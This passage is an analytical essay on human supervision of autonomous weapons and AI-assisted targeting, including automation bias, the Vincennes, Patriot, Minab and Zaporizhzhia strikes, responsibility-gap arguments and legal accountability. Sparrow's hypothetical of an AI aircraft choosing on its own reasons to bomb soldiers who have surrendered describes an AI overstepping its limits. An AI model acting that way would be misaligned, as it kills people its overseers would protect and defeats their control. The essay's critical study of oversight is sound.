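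Amoroso and Tamburrini say that the bias is demonstrably worse when people can only override decisions that a machine has already made. This is a reason to require a person's approval rather than offer only a veto, and Enemark also recommends approval where excessive trust is the greater risk. But approval can become a habit. Someone who has pressed "yes" 200 times without a mistake will probably look less carefully at the next picture. Enemark also describes "forced trust", in which people who cannot follow a fast and confusing situation may feel that they have no choice but to accept the machine's output.

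Two experiments from 2024 suggest how strongly a machine's advice can sway people's decisions to use force. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues ran simulated drone strikes with more than 500 people in total. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures, each with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to identify it and decide whether to fire. A robot gave its own opinion, which the researchers had generated at random, and participants could change their answers. When the robot disagreed, they changed their minds in most cases. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, but their final answers were right only about 50% of the time, roughly the rate expected by chance.

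The task was hard by design, so it was reasonable to want a second opinion. The mistake was giving so much weight to an adviser that nobody had shown to be reliable. A real targeting system would be right far more often than a random one, so deferring to it would do less harm on average, but its errors would be harder to spot.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from a human or an AI system, and could then change their answers. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Short courses such as Lucas's proposed eight-hour seminar might therefore teach soldiers just enough to make them overconfident. However, the study compared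 people who already differed in what they knew, so it doesn't prove that a short course would have this effect.

Neither experiment used trained crews, and nobody's life depended on the answers. Training and responsibility might make operators more careful, or more trusting if the system is right in most training exercises. Feldman and colleagues argue that regular use builds people's trust until they hand over responsibility without noticing and turn their attention elsewhere. They advise designers to assume that any handover to a machine will be total.

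The same authors expect the human role to shrink over time unless a treaty prevents it. When a system works well, militaries come under pressure to let it do more, until the human is what they call a "killswitch operator", monitoring a weapon that is always on. Speed adds to the pressure, because an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Bell replies that unrestrained weapons tend to be brittle and easy to fool, so the faster army may be making itself more vulnerable. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that limiting attacks to the speed of human reactions lowers the risk that opposing machines will start an unintended conflict. Both replies are persuasive for conflicts between great powers, but less so for a crew that has to stop an incoming missile.

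### Two shootdowns

Supervisors can also fail by misreading correct information from a machine. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner seven minutes after it took off. The ship's Aegis system had recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but the US Navy's inquiry found that members of the crew reported it as a fighter descending towards the ship. They were in a gunfight with Iranian boats and expected an air attack, and under stress they interpreted what they saw to fit that expectation. The captain then approved the missile launch.

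The *Vincennes* therefore had the strictest of the three arrangements, and the error came from the crew. The case shows designers of supervision that a human check can introduce errors as well as remove them.

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 look more like cases of automation bias. During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the three airmen aboard the two aircraft. Feldman and colleagues name trust in the system as a contributing factor in such losses. According to the British Ministry of Defence's account of the Tornado shootdown, several small weaknesses left the Patriot crew with little information besides the system's classification. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the electronic signal used to identify aircraft, probably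 because its equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide.

They also had few ways to check, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. Their training had focused on recognising threats in general, and much less on spotting false alarms. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later observed that the Patriot system operated largely automatically and that crews learned to trust its software.

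If the object had been a missile, a minute's delay could have killed the crew, so it would be unfair to say that they simply obeyed a computer. But a person with one minute and one source of information can add very little to the software's assessment, so the crew's decision was not, for practical purposes, a check on the software.

### The school at Minab

A more recent case concerns software that helps people choose targets. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The article cites officials involved in an internal Pentagon inquiry, who described a series of preventable failures: old intelligence, too little time to settle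 on targets, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI.

The AI was mainly Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help staff find and rank targets. It is not an autonomous weapon, and neither is a Tomahawk that flies to coordinates people have chosen. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that no report establishes that AI decided by itself to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, has said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

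The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images showed walls, separate entrances and a playground. An intelligence analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility.

In March, former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans were to blame because they had fed Maven the outdated information. Hindustan Times' later article *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* adds that, according to officials, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. If so, they took the lack of a warning to mean that the data was sound. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.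 It has since built tools to review intelligence again and flag inconsistencies, which suggests that such a check was technically possible.

Military Times reports Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. But better image recognition would not necessarily have helped at Minab, because the database had the building's location right and was wrong about what the building was for.

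US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. If a careful last review took half an hour per target, 1,000 reviews would take 500 hours, the work of about 42 people in one 12-hour shift. A large headquarters could plan for that. A building also doesn't move, so unlike the Patriot crew, the staff could have made most of these checks months earlier. The officials traced the rush to the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault, so it came from a human decision and not from the target.

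The evidence comes from unnamed officials who said they could share only part of what they knew, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, with AI's role unresolved. The case therefore cannot show how much of the error Maven caused, and it is not direct evidence about weapons that select targets after launch. If the officials are right, it still shows that human approval of a target can fail even when the target is fixed and visible from space.

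Governments have been slow to make such reviews stricter. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, the United States and Russia pushed to weaken some of the wording in the UN experts' report that September on human review of AI-generated targets.

### What makes a veto real

An operator with a stop button may still be unable to stop the weapon in practice. The cases suggest that the operator also needs time, which the Patriot crew did not have. Designers can provide some of that time. Enemark suggests limiting how fast the AI processes information so that it doesn't overwhelm the people who work with it. For a searching weapon, a two-minute delay between matching a target and striking it may mean missing a few targets. The same delay would be fatal against an incoming missile, so a crew facing one can supervise only the choice of mode and of the airspace to defend.

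Having time to review a strike helps little without independent information. Suppose the operator in the truck example has time to check every match, but sees only the heat image that misled the software. The operator might then reject 20% of the trucks instead of 90%. Even if the operator had to approve each strike, the weapons would hit 3.2 trucks on average, compared with 4.0 if nobody were watching. A second sensor, a recent photograph or a telephone call to someone near the road could protect those trucks better than a second operator with the same screen.

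Finally, refusing must not count against the person who refuses. Most doubtful cases will end in a strike if operators have to justify refusals in writing but not approvals, or if commanders rate crews by the number of targets they hit. This condition has less direct evidence than the other two, although the officials' account of the urgency before Minab supports it. Even then, a launcher that an operator wrongly spares may fire on a city, and the operator will have to live with that. But commanders can treat an honest refusal as part of the job and ask for the reasons behind approvals as well.

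Armed forces could test whether their operators have this power. Airport security systems insert false images of weapons into X-ray pictures to check that the staff are still looking. In exercises, a commander could likewise insert civilian vehicles that the software labels as launchers and count how many of the simulated attacks the crew stops. If the crew lets most of them proceed, the commander should plan the next launch as though the weapon had no link.

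## Answering for a wrong strike

When a supervisor fails to stop a bad strike, or a weapon has no supervisor, people can only find out what went wrong and respond afterwards. Under the principles, people should take much the same steps as after any other weapon's error. They report the strike, preserve the records and investigate, and the armed forces then correct the causes and discipline anyone at fault.

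### From the first report to the correction

Deveraux thinks unintended engagements are inevitable once armies use these weapons, and that such an engagement need not end a commander's career. He would write reporting duties into policy and give investigators the expertise to find technical faults. They would examine the whole mission, including how the staff identified the target and why they chose that weapon. He also cites a US paper from the 2021 UN talks, which adds disciplinary and punitive measures "as appropriate". He objects to the same word, "appropriate", in the Pentagon's directive.

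Even reporting a wrong strike may be difficult. Deveraux accepts that many strikes deep in enemy territory would go unobserved, and that the unit might not know a strike had happened. He suggests using reconnaissance to check afterwards and tracking every activated weapon digitally. But a headquarters that launches twenty munitions and gets six back knows only that the other fourteen attacked something, crashed or were shot down. The first report of a wrong strike may come from the enemy or from journalists.

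Records are also easy to lose, because a loitering munition destroys most of the evidence it carries when it explodes. If it has no data link, its owners have only what they saved before launch, so they should save the software version, the target profile, the match threshold, the order and the intelligence behind the order.

Deveraux would send mission reports and lessons to everyone who develops the weapons, trains their users or uses them. He suggests a database of mishaps like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation safety. This would help armies notice when a weapon starts making more mistakes than it should. In the quieter area of the earlier truck example, the looser setting leads to between four and five wrong strikes in every 20 even when the weapon performs as tested. If nine of 20 went wrong, there would be about a 2% probability of that happening by chance, and investigators should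 suspect that the traffic or the software had changed. Investigators could notice this only if units also reported their successful missions.

After an aircraft accident, the US Air Force normally runs a safety investigation, in which witnesses can speak in confidence, separately from the legal investigation. Deveraux wants one effort both to identify who is accountable and to help units learn. But an operator who expects punishment has a reason to say less, so armies would probably learn more from two inquiries that share the physical evidence but not the confidential interviews.

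### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August. According to The Insider's account of it, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators directed the drone to that station, and its software chose what to hit on the final stretch. The software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching the station.

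The deaths and the place are well established, although Outlook India notes that Ukraine's state news agency first reported two deaths and nine injuries. The software's actions are inferred from evidence listed in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's findings. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers inside such drones. The data was unencrypted, so they could view stored images of the terrain and code that reportedly showed which objects the drone would attack.

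These grounds are not equally strong. The Polish newspaper article *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* (Rzeczpospolita) points out that missing antennas would not prove that software chose the target, since a drone can fly a preset route without a radio. The code is better evidence, but it shows only what the drone could recognise, not what it did recognise in its last seconds. Only images or a log from the flight could settle that, and the accounts of the investigation mention neither.

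Nvidia confirmed that the modules in the newspaper's photographs are its product, but they came from two other drones that had not exploded. Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The findings come from Ukrainian officials and from experts who examined the wreckage, and Russia has not publicly confirmed autonomous targeting.

Some of this caution disappeared as the story spread. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Rzeczpospolita reports that she said this would be so if the findings were confirmed, while The Insider reports her judgment without the condition. The incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, logged the strike as *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026). Its AI-generated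 summary states that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station", although people reportedly chose the station and the drone hit a building short of it. Designers who relied on this entry would look for a fault in how the software selects targets, when the drone may instead have failed to avoid a wall.

It was probably not the first killing by an autonomous drone either. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), a Ukrainian manufacturer has said that two years earlier, ten of its drones flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy whatever they met, and killed two Russian soldiers.

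The Zaporizhzhia drone may not count as autonomous under the American definition. If operators selected the station and the software chose only which tank there to hit, the drone resembles the CBU-105, whose skeets select among vehicles in a column that a person has picked. On the published evidence, people chose the station and trained the software to look for propane tanks, and the software did not interpret the laws of war, although Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that analysts see the strike as leaving that interpretation to machines.

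### Who would answer for what

Work lists eight possible causes for investigators to consider after an unintended engagement. The table applies them to Zaporizhzhia. The middle column gives examples of what might point to each cause, not findings.

| Possible cause | What might point to it | Who would answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty design | The drone could not steer round obstacles near a target | Designers |
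| Inadequate testing | Nobody had tried the drone among buildings | Testers, and whoever approved its use |
| Operator error or improper use | Somebody entered a bad approach route | The operator |
| Poor training | The operator had never learned to plan an approach | Trainers and the commander |
| Faulty intelligence | Files wrongly showed military fuel at the station | Intelligence staff |
| Misidentification | The software took part of the building for a tank | Designers, and a commander who knew the error rate |
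| Malfunction | A motor or a control surface failed | The manufacturer or the maintenance crew |
| Enemy action | A decoy drew the drone off course | Perhaps nobody |

The publicly known facts best fit faulty design or inadequate testing. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, so a commander may also have to answer for testing an unproven weapon over a city.

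But the list leaves out the most serious possibility, that somebody deliberately attacked a civilian object. A petrol station can be a lawful target if an army uses it, but nothing published shows that this one was. Rzeczpospolita reports that, according to local services, the drones' targets included petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military sites. If the station was civilian, an accurate hit on its tanks would also have been wrong, and might have killed more people. Work's duty to investigate covers only unintended engagements, so an army could follow it and never examine a strike that went as planned. Additional Protocol I fills this gap by requiring commanders who learn of violations by people under their control to start disciplinary or criminal proceedings where appropriate.

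On these facts, the commander would answer first for choosing the station, and then for sending an experimental drone there while people were present. The operator would answer for launching it and for any mistake in the settings, but not for failing to stop it, because a drone without an antenna cannot receive an order to stop. An operator who knew the target was an ordinary petrol station should have refused to launch the drone.

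The designers would answer for the obstacle that the drone failed to avoid. Those who trained it on propane tanks would also answer for the target profile, if they knew where the army meant to use it. Nvidia's engineers are in a different position because they built a general-purpose computer that costs a few hundred dollars and did not decide what the drone would treat as a target. Nvidia says it does not sell the computer in Russia and cannot trace every one that resellers pass on.

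Neither side can complete the investigation alone. Ukraine has the wreckage, while Russia has the orders, the test results and the people involved but cannot examine the site. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons*, an opinion piece about the strike, calls for international rules on incident reporting, forensic work and the authority to investigate. The fact-finding commission for serious violations, created by Article 90 of Protocol I, already has part of this task, but it needs the consent of the states concerned, and Russia withdrew its standing consent in 2019.

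### Sparrow's responsibility gap

In Zaporizhzhia it is hard to learn who was responsible. Sparrow argued in 2007 that with some future weapons, nobody would be responsible. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine causes a wrong and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible for it.

He first argues that a war is fought justly only if someone can answer for each death, because killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin. The relatives of the dead are also entitled to know who was responsible and why. Accidents with any weapon sometimes make it impossible to hold anyone responsible, but he considers it unethical to use a weapon that typically makes this impossible.

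He then imagines that an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The AI has its own reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and nothing has malfunctioned. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime.

Sparrow considers three candidates for blame: the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine. The programmers are at fault if they were negligent, but they may have warned buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets. An autonomous system can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as an officer does when firing artillery, but Sparrow thinks this comparison fails once the machine really chooses its own targets,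 because the officer would be blamed for decisions he did not control. The machine could be responsible only if people could punish it. It would have to suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy, and we would have to owe it amends if it turned out to be innocent.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are autonomous enough to escape their commander's control but not enough to bear responsibility themselves. So he concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. In *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, Danaher (2017) calls Sparrow's summary of this dilemma the classic statement of the argument.

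Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than people often suppose. He says existing autonomous weapons, including LOCAAS, are still like other long-range weapons that may go astray. His argument concerns machines that act on something like their own beliefs and values, and revise them through experience. A drone that looks for propane tanks is far from being such a machine. If nobody ever answers for Zaporizhzhia, it will be because of secrecy and a lack of access to suspects.

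Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers also seems to weaken his argument. If a commander armed ten-year-olds and sent them into a village, and they killed the villagers, most people would blame him more for having used children. He would not have controlled each shot, but he had no right to create the danger. The same could be said of an officer who releases a machine whose choices nobody can predict. Sparrow could reply that this makes the officer responsible for the release and not for killing a particular person, so the relatives still lack the answer they are owed. That is a real loss, but artillery, which Sparrow accepts, causes it too.

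### Sharing responsibility, or accepting it in advance

One reply to Sparrow is that he looks for a single culprit. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to assign responsibility for what these weapons do. Similarly, when an artillery shell hits the wrong house, the fault may lie with the gunner, the observer, the officer who approved the fire or several of them, and nobody concludes that artillery creates a gap in responsibility.

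Shared responsibility works badly when everyone can point to someone else. The designers say they disclosed the error rate, the commander says the weapon had passed its tests, and the operator says the order came from above. All three statements may be true. An army can reduce the problem by recording in advance who made each decision, such as setting the threshold, judging the traffic acceptable or approving the launch. Investigators then know whom to question about each one.

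Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard propose another answer, which *A Moral Bind?* (2023) examines. They would allow the use of an autonomous weapon only if some person accepts responsibility beforehand for anything it does that nobody could have predicted or intended. They call this a "moral gambit" because the person goes ahead hoping that no such thing will happen. The responsibility must also be fair, and the person must accept it as a judgment on their own moral character. The proposal includes institutional safeguards.

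This resembles Work's view that people must take responsibility for uncertainty itself. It also answers part of Sparrow's worry about fairness, if the officer was free not to launch. The victims' relatives would know the name of the person responsible.

The condition of freedom matters a great deal in an army. If a colonel orders a lieutenant to launch and to sign the form, the lieutenant has not really accepted anything. The person who signs should therefore have the authority to cancel the launch. A related proposal would make this acceptance a requirement of high office, so that people who enjoy the prestige of command also risk blame for events they could not foresee.

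A signature also means little if the signatory faces no consequences. It would mean more if the signatory had to meet investigators, explain the decision publicly where secrecy allows, and give up command if the explanation was poor. Accepting responsibility can settle who answers for a risk, but the risk still needs its own justification. A reckless general might accept responsibility for any launch, and that would not make it more acceptable to the people it endangers.

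### When blame lands on the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish has described a different failure, in which people blame the wrong person. She calls it a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human closest to an automated system takes the blame, which protects the system and the people who built it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although a light on their panel had misled them. The light showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, and the valve was stuck open.

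Sparrow's unfairly punished officer is in a similar position, but Elish's worry does not depend on futuristic machines. Suppose designers set a low threshold for a strike, officials cut the training course, and a commander assigns one operator to forty weapons. The operator then has six seconds to veto a wrong strike and fails to do it in time. The operator's error is easy to find because the log records it with a time, while the earlier decisions are spread over years of meetings.

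Under Deveraux's framework, an inquiry into the whole mission would look well beyond the operator, but his certificates might also make it easier to say that a qualified person misused a sound weapon. He wants mishap reports to go to the organisation that owns the doctrine and training, which would have an interest in finding operator error instead of poor training. Civil aviation in the United States avoids this conflict by having one agency regulate flying and an independent one investigate crashes. An inquiry into an autonomous weapon needs similar independence from the people who designed it, approved it and trained its users.

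Investigators can also use a test from aviation safety by asking whether another competent person in the same position, with the same information, would probably have done the same. Punishing the operator will not prevent the next wrong strike if most trained operators would also have missed the error in six seconds, but the operator is more to blame if most would have caught it.

People can also blame the machine. Rzeczpospolita quotes Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, as saying that machines now make the decision to strike. His alarm is understandable, but people who blame the drone may pay less attention to whoever sent it to a petrol station.

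### What courts can do about commanders and states

Criminal law deals most easily with a commander who orders an unlawful attack. In March 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for two senior Russian commanders over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity system. The prosecution did not need to show that they had guided any missile themselves. Likewise, someone who knowingly chose a civilian petrol station as a target could not use the fact that software picked which fuel tank to hit as a defence.

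Command responsibility is a separate doctrine that covers crimes by a commander's subordinates. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, military commanders are liable if they knew or should have known that forces under their effective control were committing crimes, or were about to, and did not take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. A general who learned that his units were sending drones to civilian petrol stations and did nothing could be guilty under this doctrine. But the doctrine requires a crime by a person. A drone is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so if only the weapon went wrong, there was no crime for the commander to prevent or punish.

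The prosecution must also prove what the accused intended and knew. Under the Rome Statute, the accused must generally have meant to cause the result or known that it would occur in the ordinary course of events. Protocol I refers to "wilful" attacks, which the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took to include reckless attacks but not merely negligent ones.

In the truck example, the chance of hitting at least one truck at the looser setting is about 63% in the quieter area and 98% in the busier one. A commander who knew these figures would be close to certain of hitting a truck only in the busier area, and at most reckless in the quieter one. Even in the busier area, the prosecution might have to show that the commander directed the attack at the trucks, rather than accepted their loss as incidental to an attack on launchers. A commander who never asked for the figures might be only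 negligent, which is usually not enough for a war crime. Good reporting therefore has legal consequences, because a commander who has received reports that half the strikes hit trucks will find it much harder to claim ignorance about the next launch.

A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Article 91 of Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do. The party must compensate for violations if the case demands it, even if nobody identifies the officer who launched the strike. But this applies only if there was a violation, and a reasonable mistake in a lawful attack often isn't one. Lucas's idea of compensating victims without proof of fault would help in such cases.

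Families who want a state to pay for a wrong strike usually depend on their own government to bring an international claim, and few courts can hear one without the other state's consent. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability.

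### Why designers rarely face a court

An engineer who sets a match threshold in peacetime may affect more strikes than any single commander, but prosecutors would find it much harder to build a case against the engineer. Under the Rome Statute, a person who helps with a crime is generally liable only if they acted in order to facilitate it. The engineer may have had no particular war in mind, and one who wanted the weapon to hit launchers did not act in order to kill truck drivers. Testers, buyers, commanders and operators also made decisions between the design and the strike. The International Criminal Court tries people, not companies, and a team whose records are secret may have made the choice that mattered.

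Suppliers can also be held responsible. In 1946 a British military court convicted two men whose firm had supplied poison gas to Auschwitz, because it found that they knew what the gas was for. Whoever trained the Zaporizhzhia drones to recognise propane tanks may be closer to those two men than to the peacetime engineer, since the war was already under way. A prosecutor would still have to identify these people and prove that they knew the drones would attack civilian sites.

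Civil claims are also hard to win. Families of passengers on the Iranian airliner sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992) an American appeals court rejected both claims, reasoning that in wartime nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom authorised military force is directed. American contractors have a further defence when the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A company that falsified test results could still be charged with defrauding the government, but that charge would not be for the deaths.

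There are decent reasons for some of this protection. If engineers risked prison for every error a soldier made with their product, many careful ones would leave the work to less careful people. It would also be unjust to convict someone for an outcome they tried to prevent.

But designers can be morally answerable without being criminals, or even at fault. An engineer who learns that her software classified a family's lorry as a launcher should help investigators understand why, warn every unit that uses the same version, and press for the software's withdrawal if she cannot fix it. She has these duties even if her work met every standard at the time. Armies and companies can enforce many of them through contracts that require designers to keep records, report newly discovered faults and help with inquiries.

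The claim that humans stay responsible for autonomous weapons because they design them is largely right as a moral claim. But as armies move decisions from operators to designers, they move them away from the people whom courts can most easily hold to account. An army that relies on design as the main human contribution should therefore require a named official to approve the target profile and the threshold before each campaign, with the test results attached. That official would make a wartime decision about a known use, and could answer for it in a way that an engineer who worked on the weapon years before the war could not.
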